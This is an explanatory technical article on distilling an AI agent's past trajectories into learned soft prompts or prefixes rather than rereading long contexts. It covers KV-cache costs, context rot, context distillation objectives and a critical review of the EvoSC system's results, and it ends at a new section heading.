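# Distilling an AI agent's experience into learned prompts instead of a longer context

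## Why would an agent need anything other than a longer context window?

A learned prompt is a small set of trained vectors (lists of numbers) that developers place before a language model's input without changing the model itself. Researchers first used learned prompts to adapt a model to one task with little computation, and some now use them as memory for AI agents. The agent attempts many tasks, and training then stores the useful effect of those attempts in the vectors, so the model doesn't have to read about them as text. This step is called consolidation. The simpler alternative is to have the agent reread its old records. Models can now read whole novels at once, so the case for training a prompt depends on the drawbacks of rereading.

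### Agents, trajectories and frozen models

An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It reads a task, issues an action such as a database query or a shell command, reads the result, and picks the next action. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. In *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence (I, A₁, F₁, …, A_T, F_T), where I holds the instructions and the task, each A is an action, and each F is the resulting feedback. The model chooses each action based on I and all earlier actions and feedback, so those earlier steps have to be in its context window as text.

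Once the attempt is over, that text is no longer in the model's input. A model's output depends on its input and on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and normal use changes only the input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from January 2026, explains that praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights, and that an assistant that seems to remember someone is looking up notes in a separate database. Researchers call a model frozen when its weights stay fixed while they train something else. Each new session starts with a new input and the same weights, so Yu and colleagues describe today's agents as "stateless entities that reset after every session".

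The simplest remedy is to paste old trajectories into the new input. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on long series of related tasks, giving the agent its most recent successes before each new task. On database tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, went from 19% success with no past trajectories to 78% with 64 of them. Experience clearly helps, at least when the model starts out weak. Qwen2.5 32B, which started at 82%, did slightly worse with most amounts of history and never improved.

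### What rereading costs

The context window is the limited stretch of text a model can read at once. Its size is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text, and English averages about 1.33 tokens per word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) lists windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. The larger window could hold all of *War and Peace*. Agents can fill this space quickly. In the paper's experiments, Opus 4.5's median attempt at a real software repair grew to 32,000 tokens, so its window would hold six such attempts.

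Even when the history fits, someone has to pay for it, and the reason lies in how a model reads. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that stands for the token (4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the model computes three further vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token i it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to i, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those shares:

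output(i) = Σ share(i, j) · value(j), with share(i, j) proportional to exp(query(i) · key(j) / √d)

where d is the length of the key. This operation is attention. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software stores them instead of computing them afresh for every new word. The store is the KV cache. As Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, lay out, work then falls into two phases: prefill, which builds the cache for the whole input, and decode, which produces the answer token by token and consults the cache each time.

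The cache grows with each token read. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number, the 2 standing for one key and one value. (Heads are parallel copies of the attention step inside a layer.) *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and 8 key-value heads for the 8B model, and its dimension of 4,096 divided over 32 attention heads makes the head size 128. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each:

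2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

That figure is for one token, a piece of text a few letters long. Twenty trajectories of 1,500 tokens come to 30,000 tokens and take about 3.9 GB. The model's weights take roughly 16 GB in the same format, so this history adds about a quarter to the memory a single session needs. The 1,500-token estimate is not high, because the input lengths that Zheng and colleagues report work out at roughly 1,050 tokens for each past database trajectory and 3,300 for each knowledge graph trajectory (a knowledge graph is a store of linked facts).

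A provider can serve many users with one copy of a model's weights, but each session's private history needs its own cache. As Singh points out, the hardware has to move that entire cache through the processor for each token it generates. On one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the peak throughput of Llama 8B fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. For newer open models, Belcak and colleagues put the cost per generated token with a 256,000-token window at 3.6 to 7 times the cost with a 16,000-token one. Customers rarely notice the difference because providers tend to charge the same price per token at any context length.

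The provider could save the finished cache and load it again next time. That would skip prefill, but the model would still have to attend to every stored token, and the saved computation would come at the expense of much more storage. Kfir and Kfir (2026) calculate in *KV-LTM* that a year of one person's conversations with an assistant, at 30,000 tokens a day, would fill between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes as a cache, depending on the model, compared with 49 megabytes as plain text. They have modelled this system but not yet built it, though the difference is too large for implementation details to eliminate.

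The Llama arithmetic overstates the memory burden for some current designs. Qwen3.6-27B has more than three times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B but needs half as much cache per token, because only 16 of its 64 layers keep a growing cache (*Minima-KV*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache at a million tokens about 2% the size of a common baseline with the same number and size of key-value heads as Llama. For a model like this, memory alone is a weak reason to avoid rereading twenty trajectories.

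### When more history makes an agent worse

Besides adding cost, extra history can lower an agent's success rate. On Zheng and colleagues' operating-system tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 43% of the time without past trajectories, 50% with four to sixteen of them, and 42% with 32. On knowledge-graph tasks, one past success raised the score from 28% to 35%, but four gave 33%, and with sixteen the run crashed for lack of memory.

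Irrelevant history does more damage. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two dependent halves and inserted records of unrelated tasks between them. When the context reached 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, and o4-mini's fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. The agent often continued the last unrelated task instead. Both models are now old, so the size of the drop may not hold for current models.

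Newer evidence suggests that the weakness has changed more than it has gone away. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models could easily find a stated fact at almost any length, but with longer inputs they got worse at tracking a state through many changes and at inferring a pattern from many observations, such as how a particular chess player tends to move. An agent must do something close to the second task with its own past. More observations should make that task easier, but strong models improved only for a while and then got worse. The tracking scores probably understate what a working agent could do, because the tests barred models from writing code to solve those tasks and a working agent could write it.

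In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four large open models searching for answers to hard questions tended to give up or offer an unsure, wrong answer long before the window was full. At equal length, this happened more often when failed attempts made up more of the record. Telling the model to keep searching made almost no difference (58.2% of GLM-4.7's attempts on one benchmark ended this way without the instruction, 57.8% with it). Replacing the agent's history with a summary each time it grew past 32,000 tokens raised accuracy on that benchmark from 33.8% to 49.0%, but the agent made more than twice as many tool calls.

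Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the number of steps and the amount of text separately and found that success fell with the number of steps rather than the amount of text. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, with each doubling of the task length lowering the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 with the full history. The tasks were synthetic and the models mostly small or dated, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Still, the result suggests that an agent needs some of its history and that a crude cut can remove the wrong part.

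Carefully shortening an agent's context seems to do little harm. Belcak and colleagues had the agent write a short summary of its progress whenever its context reached a set limit, then start again from that summary. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Because a page of ordinary text was enough, this result weakens the case for long windows and, almost as much, for trained vectors. The experiments don't show whether summaries also work between tasks. Halfway through a repair, an agent can decide what to keep based on its current goal, but it must draw lessons from hundreds of finished tasks without knowing what its future goals will be.

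### Four places to keep experience

Papers classify agent memory in several ways, and their labels conflict. *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups caches, adapters and model weights as "parametric" memory. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) uses that word for parameters in a dedicated memory module, and calls memory held in a model's activations "latent". A learned prompt could be classed as either parametric or latent. It is easier to classify memory by where the experience is physically stored, which gives four categories.

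An agent can keep its old trajectories as text in the context window, where anyone with access to the transcript can read them. Storing experience this way costs almost nothing, but it is the most expensive to use because every call is charged for every token.

A **written store** is explicit memory, meaning readable text kept outside the model that the agent looks up when needed. The agent in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), for example, runs on Claude Opus 5.5 with unchanged weights. It reads a list of notes at the start of each simulated day, and at night it goes through the day's transcript to add, update or merge notes. People can read and edit such a store. Writing to it takes a model call or two, and using it takes a lookup plus the tokens of whatever notes enter the context. It also works with closed models, as *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes, because nothing inside the model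 has to change.

**A learned prompt** consists of vectors that can go in at the input layer, where word embeddings normally go (a soft prompt), or into the KV cache at every layer (a trained prefix). People can't read these vectors directly. Producing them takes a training run with access to the model's internals, often by context distillation, in which the model learns to act without a text as it would with the text in view. Using them takes as much compute and memory as reading a text with the same number of tokens. For example, a prefix 64 positions long would occupy 8 MiB of cache in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.9 GB for the twenty trajectories.

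Developers can store an agent's experience in the model's weights by retraining the whole model or by training a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the weight matrices that leaves the originals unchanged. People can't read the result any more than they can read a learned prompt. Retraining the whole model is the most expensive way to store experience, and it can overwrite what the model could do before (catastrophic forgetting). But experience stored in the weights costs almost nothing to use, which *MemDefrag* (2026) describes as the main advantage of this approach.

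### Auditability and behavioural control

These places differ in auditability and behavioural control as well as in price and accuracy. Auditability here means being able to find out what an agent has learned and from where. Behavioural control means being able to change or remove the effect of what it has learned.

Suppose an agent that maintains servers learned during one bad week to restart services without checking who is using them. If the habit is written in a note, an engineer can search for the line, see which incident it came from and delete it. A learned prompt trained on five hundred trajectories has no such line. The engineer can unload the whole prompt, which stops its influence at once but also loses everything useful in it. This gives the engineer coarse control but no auditability. Retrained weights can have the opposite problem. Complete training logs may show exactly which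 week the habit came from, but the only sure way to remove it is to train again without that week.

Survey writers mostly favor text. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) says external stores can precisely track where a piece of knowledge came from, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* says people can trace an agent's decisions back to specific units of written memory. The second claim is too strong, because a note in the context shows only what the agent had available. Showing that the note made the difference requires an experiment, such as removing it and running the task again. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes memory held in caches and vectors as hard to inspect, edit or attribute to evidence. It gives this as a reason for building its own system on text but does not test the claim.

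## How is a record of past attempts turned into a learned prompt?

Making a learned prompt from an agent's experience requires somewhere to store the experience and a target to train toward. The experience can be stored in a soft prompt, trained by prompt tuning, or in a prefix, trained by prefix tuning. Context distillation provides the training target. All three techniques date from 2021, and none came from research on agents.

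### Training vectors in front of a frozen model

Ordinary text at the start of an input can steer a model. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, note that a model becomes far more likely to write "Obama" when the word before it is "Barack". A developer could in principle search for the wording that best steers a model through a whole task, but the search is hard because a program can't change a word slightly and check whether the result improved. If the prompt is made of vectors instead of words, training can adjust them by any amount, and they needn't match the embedding of any real word.

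Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used the simplest form, the soft prompt. An input of n tokens, with embeddings d numbers long, enters the model as a table X with n rows and d columns. Prompt tuning puts p extra rows on top:

[P; X], where P is p × d and X is n × d

The frozen model processes all p + n rows. Training then measures how wrong the output was (the loss), works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each number of P would affect the loss, and adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce it. This calculation uses the model's weights but doesn't change them.

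Lester and colleagues repeated this for 30,000 steps on each of eight language-understanding tasks, using T5, a family of Google models. Soft prompts became more competitive with retraining the weights as the models grew, and matched it at 11 billion parameters. Using more than 20 vectors improved results only marginally, and the largest model did well with a single vector.

Training a prefix sets the keys and values at every layer directly, whereas with a soft prompt the frozen layers compute them for the extra positions from P, just as they would for words. Later tokens can therefore attend to keys and values in the prefix that no input would have produced. Each position of a trained prefix also has more trainable numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536, compared with 4,096 for a soft-prompt vector. Li and Liang trained prefixes with 0.1% as many numbers as the model to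 make GPT-2 write sentences from tables of data. The prefixes did about as well as retraining the whole model when both used the full data, and better when examples were scarce.

Li and Liang found that training a prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through an extra network, which they discarded after training. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoided the extra network by choosing better starting values for the prefix. On questions about medical records, accuracy was 29.9% when the prefix started as random numbers, 51.3% when it started as the keys and values of random real tokens, and 55.3% when it started as those of the document's opening tokens.

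### Making the same model teacher and student

Training also needs a standard to measure the output against. Lester and colleagues used labelled answers. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) trains soft prompts by reward instead. The frozen model attempts maths problems with a soft prompt in front, and training adjusts the prompt to favour whatever led to correct final answers. An agent could learn a prompt this way too, since its environment usually reports success or failure, but that gives only one result for an attempt that may have run to fifteen rounds.

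Training the prompt until the model can reproduce the old trajectories word for word makes the agent better at producing such transcripts, but the prompt should instead capture how reading them would change the agent's next action. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a toy example. A model that has the list 1, 2, …, 63 in its context expects 64 next. If the model is instead trained on that list and then given an empty context, it doesn't expect 64, because it has only learned that such lists are common. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw the same problem with documents. When they trained a prefix to predict a document's text, the model memorised the text almost perfectly but was poor at answering other kinds of questions about it.

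Askell and colleagues used context distillation. They started with a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, then trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it. Human raters slightly preferred the original with its prompt, choosing it about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues also suggested repeating the process, which they likened to loading a model with long-term memory.

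Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general method. In older forms of distillation, a large model teaches a small one. Here the teacher and student start with the same weights, but the teacher reads context, such as instructions, that the student doesn't see. On ten language tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of text overlap when given instructions. Without them, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, while reading one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

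Both papers changed the student's weights. For a learned prompt, the student is the frozen model plus P, and P is all that training may alter. The objective for an agent is then:

choose P to minimise Σₛ KL( π(· | E, hₛ) ‖ π(· | P, hₛ) )

Here π is the frozen model, which gives a probability to every possible next action (the dot stands for the action). E is the past experience, such as twenty old trajectories pasted in as text. hₛ is everything the agent has in front of it at decision s of the current task: the instructions, its earlier actions and the results. The left-hand distribution belongs to the teacher, which reads E, and the right-hand one to the student, which has P instead. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

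KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The divergence is zero when p and q agree on every action a, and it grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Since an action consists of many tokens, software usually compares p and q token by token and adds up the results. Eyuboglu and colleagues train their prefixes to minimize this kind of sum, with a document in place of E and conversations the model generates about the document in place of hₛ.

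An attempt at a task contains both the agent's decisions and the environment's responses, but *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sum needs to include only the decisions. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's decisions and the environment's responses. In any given situation, the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model took it, so dividing the teacher's probability by the student's cancels the environment's factors.

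The derivation assumes that the situations hₛ come from new attempts by the teacher, which take time in the real environment. Gou and colleagues therefore take situations from trajectories they already have and ask the teacher only for its next action. They trained weights rather than a prompt, but the shortcut would work for either. On five text-adventure games, it kept an average of 83.8% of the improvement from having the experience in context. When they extended the examples by one step, using a response that a language model had made up, it kept 57.3%.

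### From trajectories to lessons and training examples

Yu and colleagues apply these ideas to agents in EvoSC, a system that keeps written notes alongside a learned prompt. EvoSC makes the notes first. It gives the language model the full records of one successful attempt and one failed attempt, which can be at different problems, and instructs it to identify what probably caused the failure. On knowledge-graph tasks, one of the resulting lessons is to count things by listing an entity's relations, following the right one to its neighbours, and only then calling the counting function. With a second instruction, EvoSC has the model describe the method that two successful attempts share. For operating-system tasks, this produces three to six one-line rules about which command to use for what.

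Yu and colleagues put each kind of lesson into a first-in-first-out queue to keep the lessons current. Because the queue discards lessons by age alone, it drops a rule that prevents a rare but serious mistake as readily as a useless one. They also don't describe a step that tests whether a lesson is true before the agent relies on it.

"At periodic intervals", EvoSC trains the learned prompt. It takes a successful trajectory and goes through it round by round. At each round the model acts once as teacher and once as student:

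teacher's action = model( many old trajectories, this attempt so far, rules and task )

student's action = model( P, a few of those trajectories, this attempt so far, rules and task )

This differs from the general objective in one respect, because the student keeps some of the old text. P only has to make up for the trajectories that the teacher can read and the student can't. The loss then measures how improbable the student finds the teacher's action, token by token:

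loss = − Σₛ Σⱼ ln( student's probability of token j of the teacher's action at round s )

The loss is cross-entropy. The actions come from the teacher rather than the old record, so they can be better than the ones the agent took at the time.

Every trajectory in these equations is a success. EvoSC uses failures only to write lessons, and the teacher's input, as Yu and colleagues define it, doesn't include those lessons. What the agent learns from its mistakes therefore stays in readable text, and the learned prompt holds only what the model picks up from successful attempts. This is a little odd, since the paper criticizes earlier systems for ignoring failure.

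### One decision worked through

In one of the paper's knowledge-graph tasks, the agent must count the medical treatments that can have unsteadiness as a side effect. Suppose it has three possible first moves, with the invented probabilities below.

| First move | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the relations of "Unsteadiness" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
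| Follow a guessed relation | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Count straight away | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The teacher has seen attempts like this one and favours listing the relations. The untrained student leans toward guessing. The divergence between them is

0.80 · ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.40) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.785 − 0.147 − 0.090 ≈ 0.55 nats

After training it is

0.80 · ln(0.80/0.75) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.18) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.07) = 0.0516 − 0.0273 − 0.0168 ≈ 0.007 nats

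The student now makes this decision almost as the teacher does, even though it doesn't see the extra trajectories. It would still count immediately 7% of the time, compared with 5% for the teacher.

EvoSC's loss, however, uses one action that the teacher produced instead of the teacher's three probabilities. If that action is to list the relations, the loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20 before training and −ln 0.75 = 0.29 after. Neither number reflects that the teacher gave guessing three times the probability it gave counting.

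A training step changes each of the scores from which the student computes its probabilities, in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. For the three moves, this difference is +0.50, −0.25 and −0.25 when the target is the full distribution, and +0.70, −0.40 and −0.30 when the target is a sampled "list the relations". But in one draw out of five, the teacher picks another move. If it picks guessing, the differences are −0.30, +0.60 and −0.30, and the step makes the best move less likely.

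These errors average out over many draws. The sampled pushes average exactly +0.50, −0.25 and −0.25 when weighted by how often the teacher picks each move. The average cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own uncertainty (1.16 = 0.55 + 0.61 here). Training can't change that uncertainty, so minimizing either loss has the same effect. Gou and colleagues rely on this identity when they replace the KL objective with sampled actions.

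The identity holds only if the teacher samples its actions from its own probabilities. If the teacher always outputs its top choice, the loss is lowest when the student picks that move every time. A student with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.02, yet it would be 0.32 nats from the teacher and much more certain. The same thing can happen if training repeats a single sampled action many times. This does no harm and may even help when the top choice is right, but when it is wrong, the prompt makes the student choose it almost every time, even if the teacher only leaned towards it. Yu and colleagues don't state how their teacher picks its actions.

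### Does it matter which version of the loss one uses?

Snell and colleagues avoided training on single sampled answers because they waste information and make the training updates noisy. Storing a probability for each of 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens takes a lot of memory, so they estimated the distribution at each position from 100 sampled tokens. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared training on the full distribution with ordinary next-token training, using trained prefixes. On translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers and little written text, prefixes trained on the full distribution scored 33.5 on a measure of character overlap, while those trained on the next tokens of the same conversations scored 24.9. On the medical questions, using the full distribution raised the score by 3.7 percentage points.

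Gou and colleagues found almost no difference. Their average score across six text-adventure games was 43.1 with sampled tokens and 43.4 with full distributions, so they kept sampling, which takes fewer resources. The two results may be compatible. Gou and colleagues trained for 16 passes over thousands of teacher decisions from a handful of games, so the noise had a good chance to average out. They also changed the model's weights, which can store far more than a prefix. Nobody seems to have run the two comparisons under the same conditions.

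Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that sampled text can be enough to train a soft prompt, in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. Their teacher is a copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) in one field, and the student is the model before that training. They sample the teacher's answers, keep those that pass a check, and use them to train a prompt of 256 vectors with cross-entropy. On one mathematics model, the prompt closed 86.8% of the KL gap between student and teacher on questions outside the training set, although KL was not the training loss. In 22 of 23 comparisons, six of them on software and terminal tasks for agents, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the teacher's improvement in score.

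So EvoSC's choice of loss is defensible, but Zhang and colleagues' success doesn't automatically carry over to it. Their teacher had learned its skill through a long training run, while EvoSC's teacher has only what the model can pick up from reading old trajectories. Their prompt was also nearly thirteen times longer than EvoSC's, though length may matter less, since a prompt of 32 vectors recovered 90.0% of the gain on the mathematics tasks and 256 vectors recovered 93.1%. Filtering the training answers for correctness also had a modest effect, with recovery at 90.5% when only 69% of the answers were correct and 96.1% when all were.

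The version above, forward KL, weights each action by the teacher's probability, so the student is penalized most for giving too little probability to actions the teacher would take. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, which mainly penalizes actions the teacher would avoid. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) lists both among the common choices, along with a version that takes less compute because it compares only the most probable tokens. Reverse KL is usually used with a different source of situations, in which the student attempts the task and the teacher evaluates the student's own steps.

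Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use that combination to train weights on lessons from a model's past solutions. They report higher accuracy than their baselines in mathematics and text games, with less damage to other abilities. When Gou and colleagues tried the combination on two text games, it kept only 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain from experience, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% for forward KL. They attribute this to the student rarely trying the moves the experience would suggest, which leaves the teacher little chance to reinforce them. The results may differ because Ye and colleagues distil knowledge meant to transfer between problems, which a student may be able to act on more easily than the solution to one particular game, but this is a guess.

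EvoSC avoids the problem by training on recorded successes, but its student never learns from the situations its own mistakes would lead to. A prompt trained this way might help an agent start well but do little for it after it makes a mistake.

### What the agent reads at its next task

When a new task arrives, EvoSC joins everything it has into one input:

P + general rules + lessons from errors + lessons from successes + recent successful trajectories + the new task

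The learned prompt supplements written memory rather than replacing it. On some tasks, written memory appears to account for most of the benefit. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's average success on database tasks is almost the same with and without the learned prompt.

P is very small. It has 20 vectors, and if they sit at the input layer of Llama 3.1 8B, its size is

20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, or 163,840 bytes (160 KiB) at 16 bits

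That is only slightly more than the 128 KiB that one ordinary token takes in this model's KV cache. But once loaded, the prompt fills 20 positions and takes 20 × 128 KiB = 2.5 MiB of cache, the same as any other 20 tokens. The saving comes entirely from the text that the prompt makes unnecessary.

The paper is unclear about how much text that is. For the "Exp = 32" setting, Yu and colleagues give the teacher 20 trajectories and the student 8. They say the prompt absorbs 12 trajectories and works together with another 20. The numbers fit if P learns to cover the 12-trajectory difference between teacher and student, and the finished agent reads another 20 trajectories as text, for a total of 32. But the student would then have trained with 8 trajectories as text and would have to work with 20. The results table describes "Exp" only as the number of recent successes the agent receives.

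On that reading, EvoSC saves some context, but most of the history it uses would still be text in the context window. If each database trajectory is about 1,050 tokens long, as Zheng and colleagues' figures imply for the same benchmark, the 12 missing trajectories would have taken 12,600 tokens and 1.65 GB of cache. The 20 that remain take 21,000 tokens and 2.75 GB.

### Where the description of EvoSC is incomplete

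It is also unclear whether the student sees its few trajectories during training, because they appear in the equation for its action but not in the loss. If it trained without any, P would have to replace all 20 of the teacher's trajectories rather than 12, which is a harder task.

The paper's pseudocode for the working loop contains neither P nor a step that trains it. The loop adds lessons to both queues but never retrieves them, and instead writes new lessons before each task. It also needs a failed attempt to compare with a success, but saves only the successes. In the main text, the agent retrieves the "most relevant" entries from the queues, but in the pseudocode it retrieves the most recent successful trajectories. These can be very different when an agent switches between kinds of task.

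Yu and colleagues also leave out several settings needed to repeat the work. They don't specify whether P sits at the input layer or at every layer, although the notation suggests the input layer. A trained prefix, which sits at every layer, would take 2.5 MiB to store rather than 160 KiB. They don't give P's starting values, although the choice of starting values made a difference of more than twenty percentage points in Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments with prefixes. They also don't give the interval between training runs or say whether each run continues from the previous prompt or starts afresh.

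The most puzzling omission is how many trajectories the teacher read for the knowledge-graph tasks, which have the longest trajectories. Yu and colleagues report EvoSC's results on these tasks at "Exp = 16", a setting at which every agent that reread its history as text ran out of memory. The teacher also has to read its trajectories as text, but they give the split between teacher and student only for "Exp = 32", so it isn't clear how much experience could have reached the prompt.

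## How much do agents gain from prompts learned this way?

Yu and colleagues tested EvoSC on Zheng and colleagues' LifelongAgentBench tasks, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The full system beat the memory systems they compared it with, but where the tables separate the written lessons from the learned prompt, the lessons account for most of the lead. Three other papers from 2026 rely more heavily on learned prompts, with mixed results.

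### EvoSC's scores

LifelongAgentBench has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 knowledge-graph tasks. In one database task, the agent must delete the cancelled bookings of customers who have made more than five bookings but spent less than 1,000 in total. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The operating-system tasks take nine to twelve Linux commands, and the knowledge-graph tasks take two to nine queries. An agent gets at most three rounds for a database task, five for an operating-system task and fifteen for a knowledge-graph task. The tasks come in a fixed order, so experience from earlier ones can help with later ones.

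Yu and colleagues varied how many recent successes the agent could use, from none to 32 (or 16 for knowledge graphs), and ran each experiment three times. The table gives average success rates in percent. The rival in each row is the best of four systems that store experience as text.

| Tasks and model | Best rival | EvoSC | Published lead | Lead on settings both completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
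| Database, Llama | 58.4 | 65.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Database, Qwen | 75.0 | 75.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Operating system, Llama | 48.4 | 50.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Operating system, Qwen | 51.2 | 55.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Knowledge graph, Llama | 32.0 | 37.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Knowledge graph, Qwen | 27.8 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 8.3 |

The last two columns differ because the published averages leave out runs that ran out of memory. With Qwen, for example, every other method ran out of memory on database tasks at 32 successes, so their averages cover four settings while EvoSC's covers five. Leaving out these runs favours EvoSC on the knowledge-graph tasks, where its own highest score came at the setting the other methods couldn't complete.

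The paper's text is also inconsistent with its tables. Yu and colleagues write that EvoSC with Llama beats the best rival by 9.7 points on database tasks and 3.0 on operating-system tasks, but those are its leads over the second-best rival. They also write that success rises steadily with more history, but Llama's operating-system score peaked at 52.0% with four past successes and was 51.2% with 32.

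### What the learned prompt adds to the written lessons

Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation, repeating the tests with parts of the system removed. In the table below, "rereading only" is their baseline, in which the agent sees only recent successes, as text.

| Tasks and model | Rereading only | With written lessons | With lessons and learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Llama | 53.8 | 65.2 | 65.1 |
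| Database, Qwen | 72.7 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Operating system, Llama | 43.9 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Operating system, Qwen | 51.2 | 54.4 | 55.6 |

The written lessons raised the average by 2.7 to 11.4 points. Adding the learned prompt changed it by −0.1 to +1.2 points. The Qwen figures slightly overstate the prompt's effect because they again include a setting that only the full system completed. Without that setting, the prompt added 0.2 points on Qwen's database tasks and about one point, or about five tasks out of 500, on its operating-system tasks.

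The effect wasn't consistent either. With one past success, the learned prompt lowered Llama's database score from 74.0% to 71.2%. With 16 it raised the score from 75.6% to 77.2%, and with 32 it made no difference. Yu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between their three runs, so chance could explain differences this small. On Llama's database tasks, removing the lessons from errors lowered the score by 3.5 points, while removing the prompt didn't lower it at all. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that removing the prompt hurts performance most.

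The learned prompt's clearest benefit is that it lets EvoSC handle 32 past attempts within the available memory. On two 48 GB graphics cards, Qwen ran out of memory when it had to read that many, with or without the written lessons. EvoSC completed the run because it reads fewer attempts as text and leaves the rest to the prompt. But on these tasks, completing the run did not produce a better score than using fewer attempts. EvoSC solved 56.4% of the operating-system tasks with 32 attempts, while the version without a learned prompt solved 58.8% with sixteen. On database tasks, EvoSC solved 76.2% with 32 attempts, below the 76.8% that both versions reached with four.

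The results on knowledge-graph tasks are better evidence for the prompt. EvoSC did best on these tasks with sixteen past successes, a setting in which all four rivals ran out of memory. It scored 42.7% with Llama and 45.2% with Qwen, compared with at most 39.4% and 39.6% with fewer past successes. However, the paper's tables don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the lessons on these tasks, and the ablation appears only as a chart.

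It is also unclear whether rereading had to fail. Yu and colleagues blame the limited context window in one passage and the hardware in another. Zheng and colleagues report that Llama's input averages 56,409 tokens with sixteen knowledge-graph trajectories, less than half of its context window. At 128 KiB per token, the cache would take about 7.4 GB of the 96 GB available across the GPUs, and the weights another 16 GB. The failures may therefore come from how the software processes long inputs, or from a few unusually long attempts. Zheng and colleagues' main run failed with sixteen trajectories, but another of their experiments completed at that setting, with a 32% success rate.

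That experiment also tested a way to save memory without training. The agent splits its past attempts into groups, answers once with each group in view, and takes a vote among the answers. With sixteen groups of one attempt each, Llama's average input fell to 11,002 tokens and its success rate was 34%. Qwen's success rate rose from 19% to 36%. EvoSC's scores are higher, but comparisons between papers are unreliable on this benchmark. For Llama rereading sixteen successes on database tasks, Zheng and colleagues report 75% in their main experiment and 61% in the one on voting, while Yu and colleagues report 69%. These differences are many times larger than the effect of the learned prompt. With 32 successes, Zheng and colleagues report 77% for simple rereading, almost the same as EvoSC's 77.8%.

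Lai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, tested EvoSC under much tighter limits. The agent could write only 128 tokens per database or knowledge-graph task and 512 per operating-system task, including any lessons it wrote for later, and could retrieve one memory at a time. With Qwen 2.5 14B, EvoSC did worse than an agent with no memory on database tasks (19.2% against 25.2%) and knowledge-graph tasks (27.3% against 30.7%), and equally well on operating-system tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it beat the agent with no memory on all three, by 3.0 to 6.0 points. The DeepSeek runs used a provider's interface, which doesn't allow training vectors inside the model, and Lai and colleagues say all adaptation in their tests happened in external memory. Their results therefore probably test only EvoSC's written lessons.

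### One prompt for each solved problem

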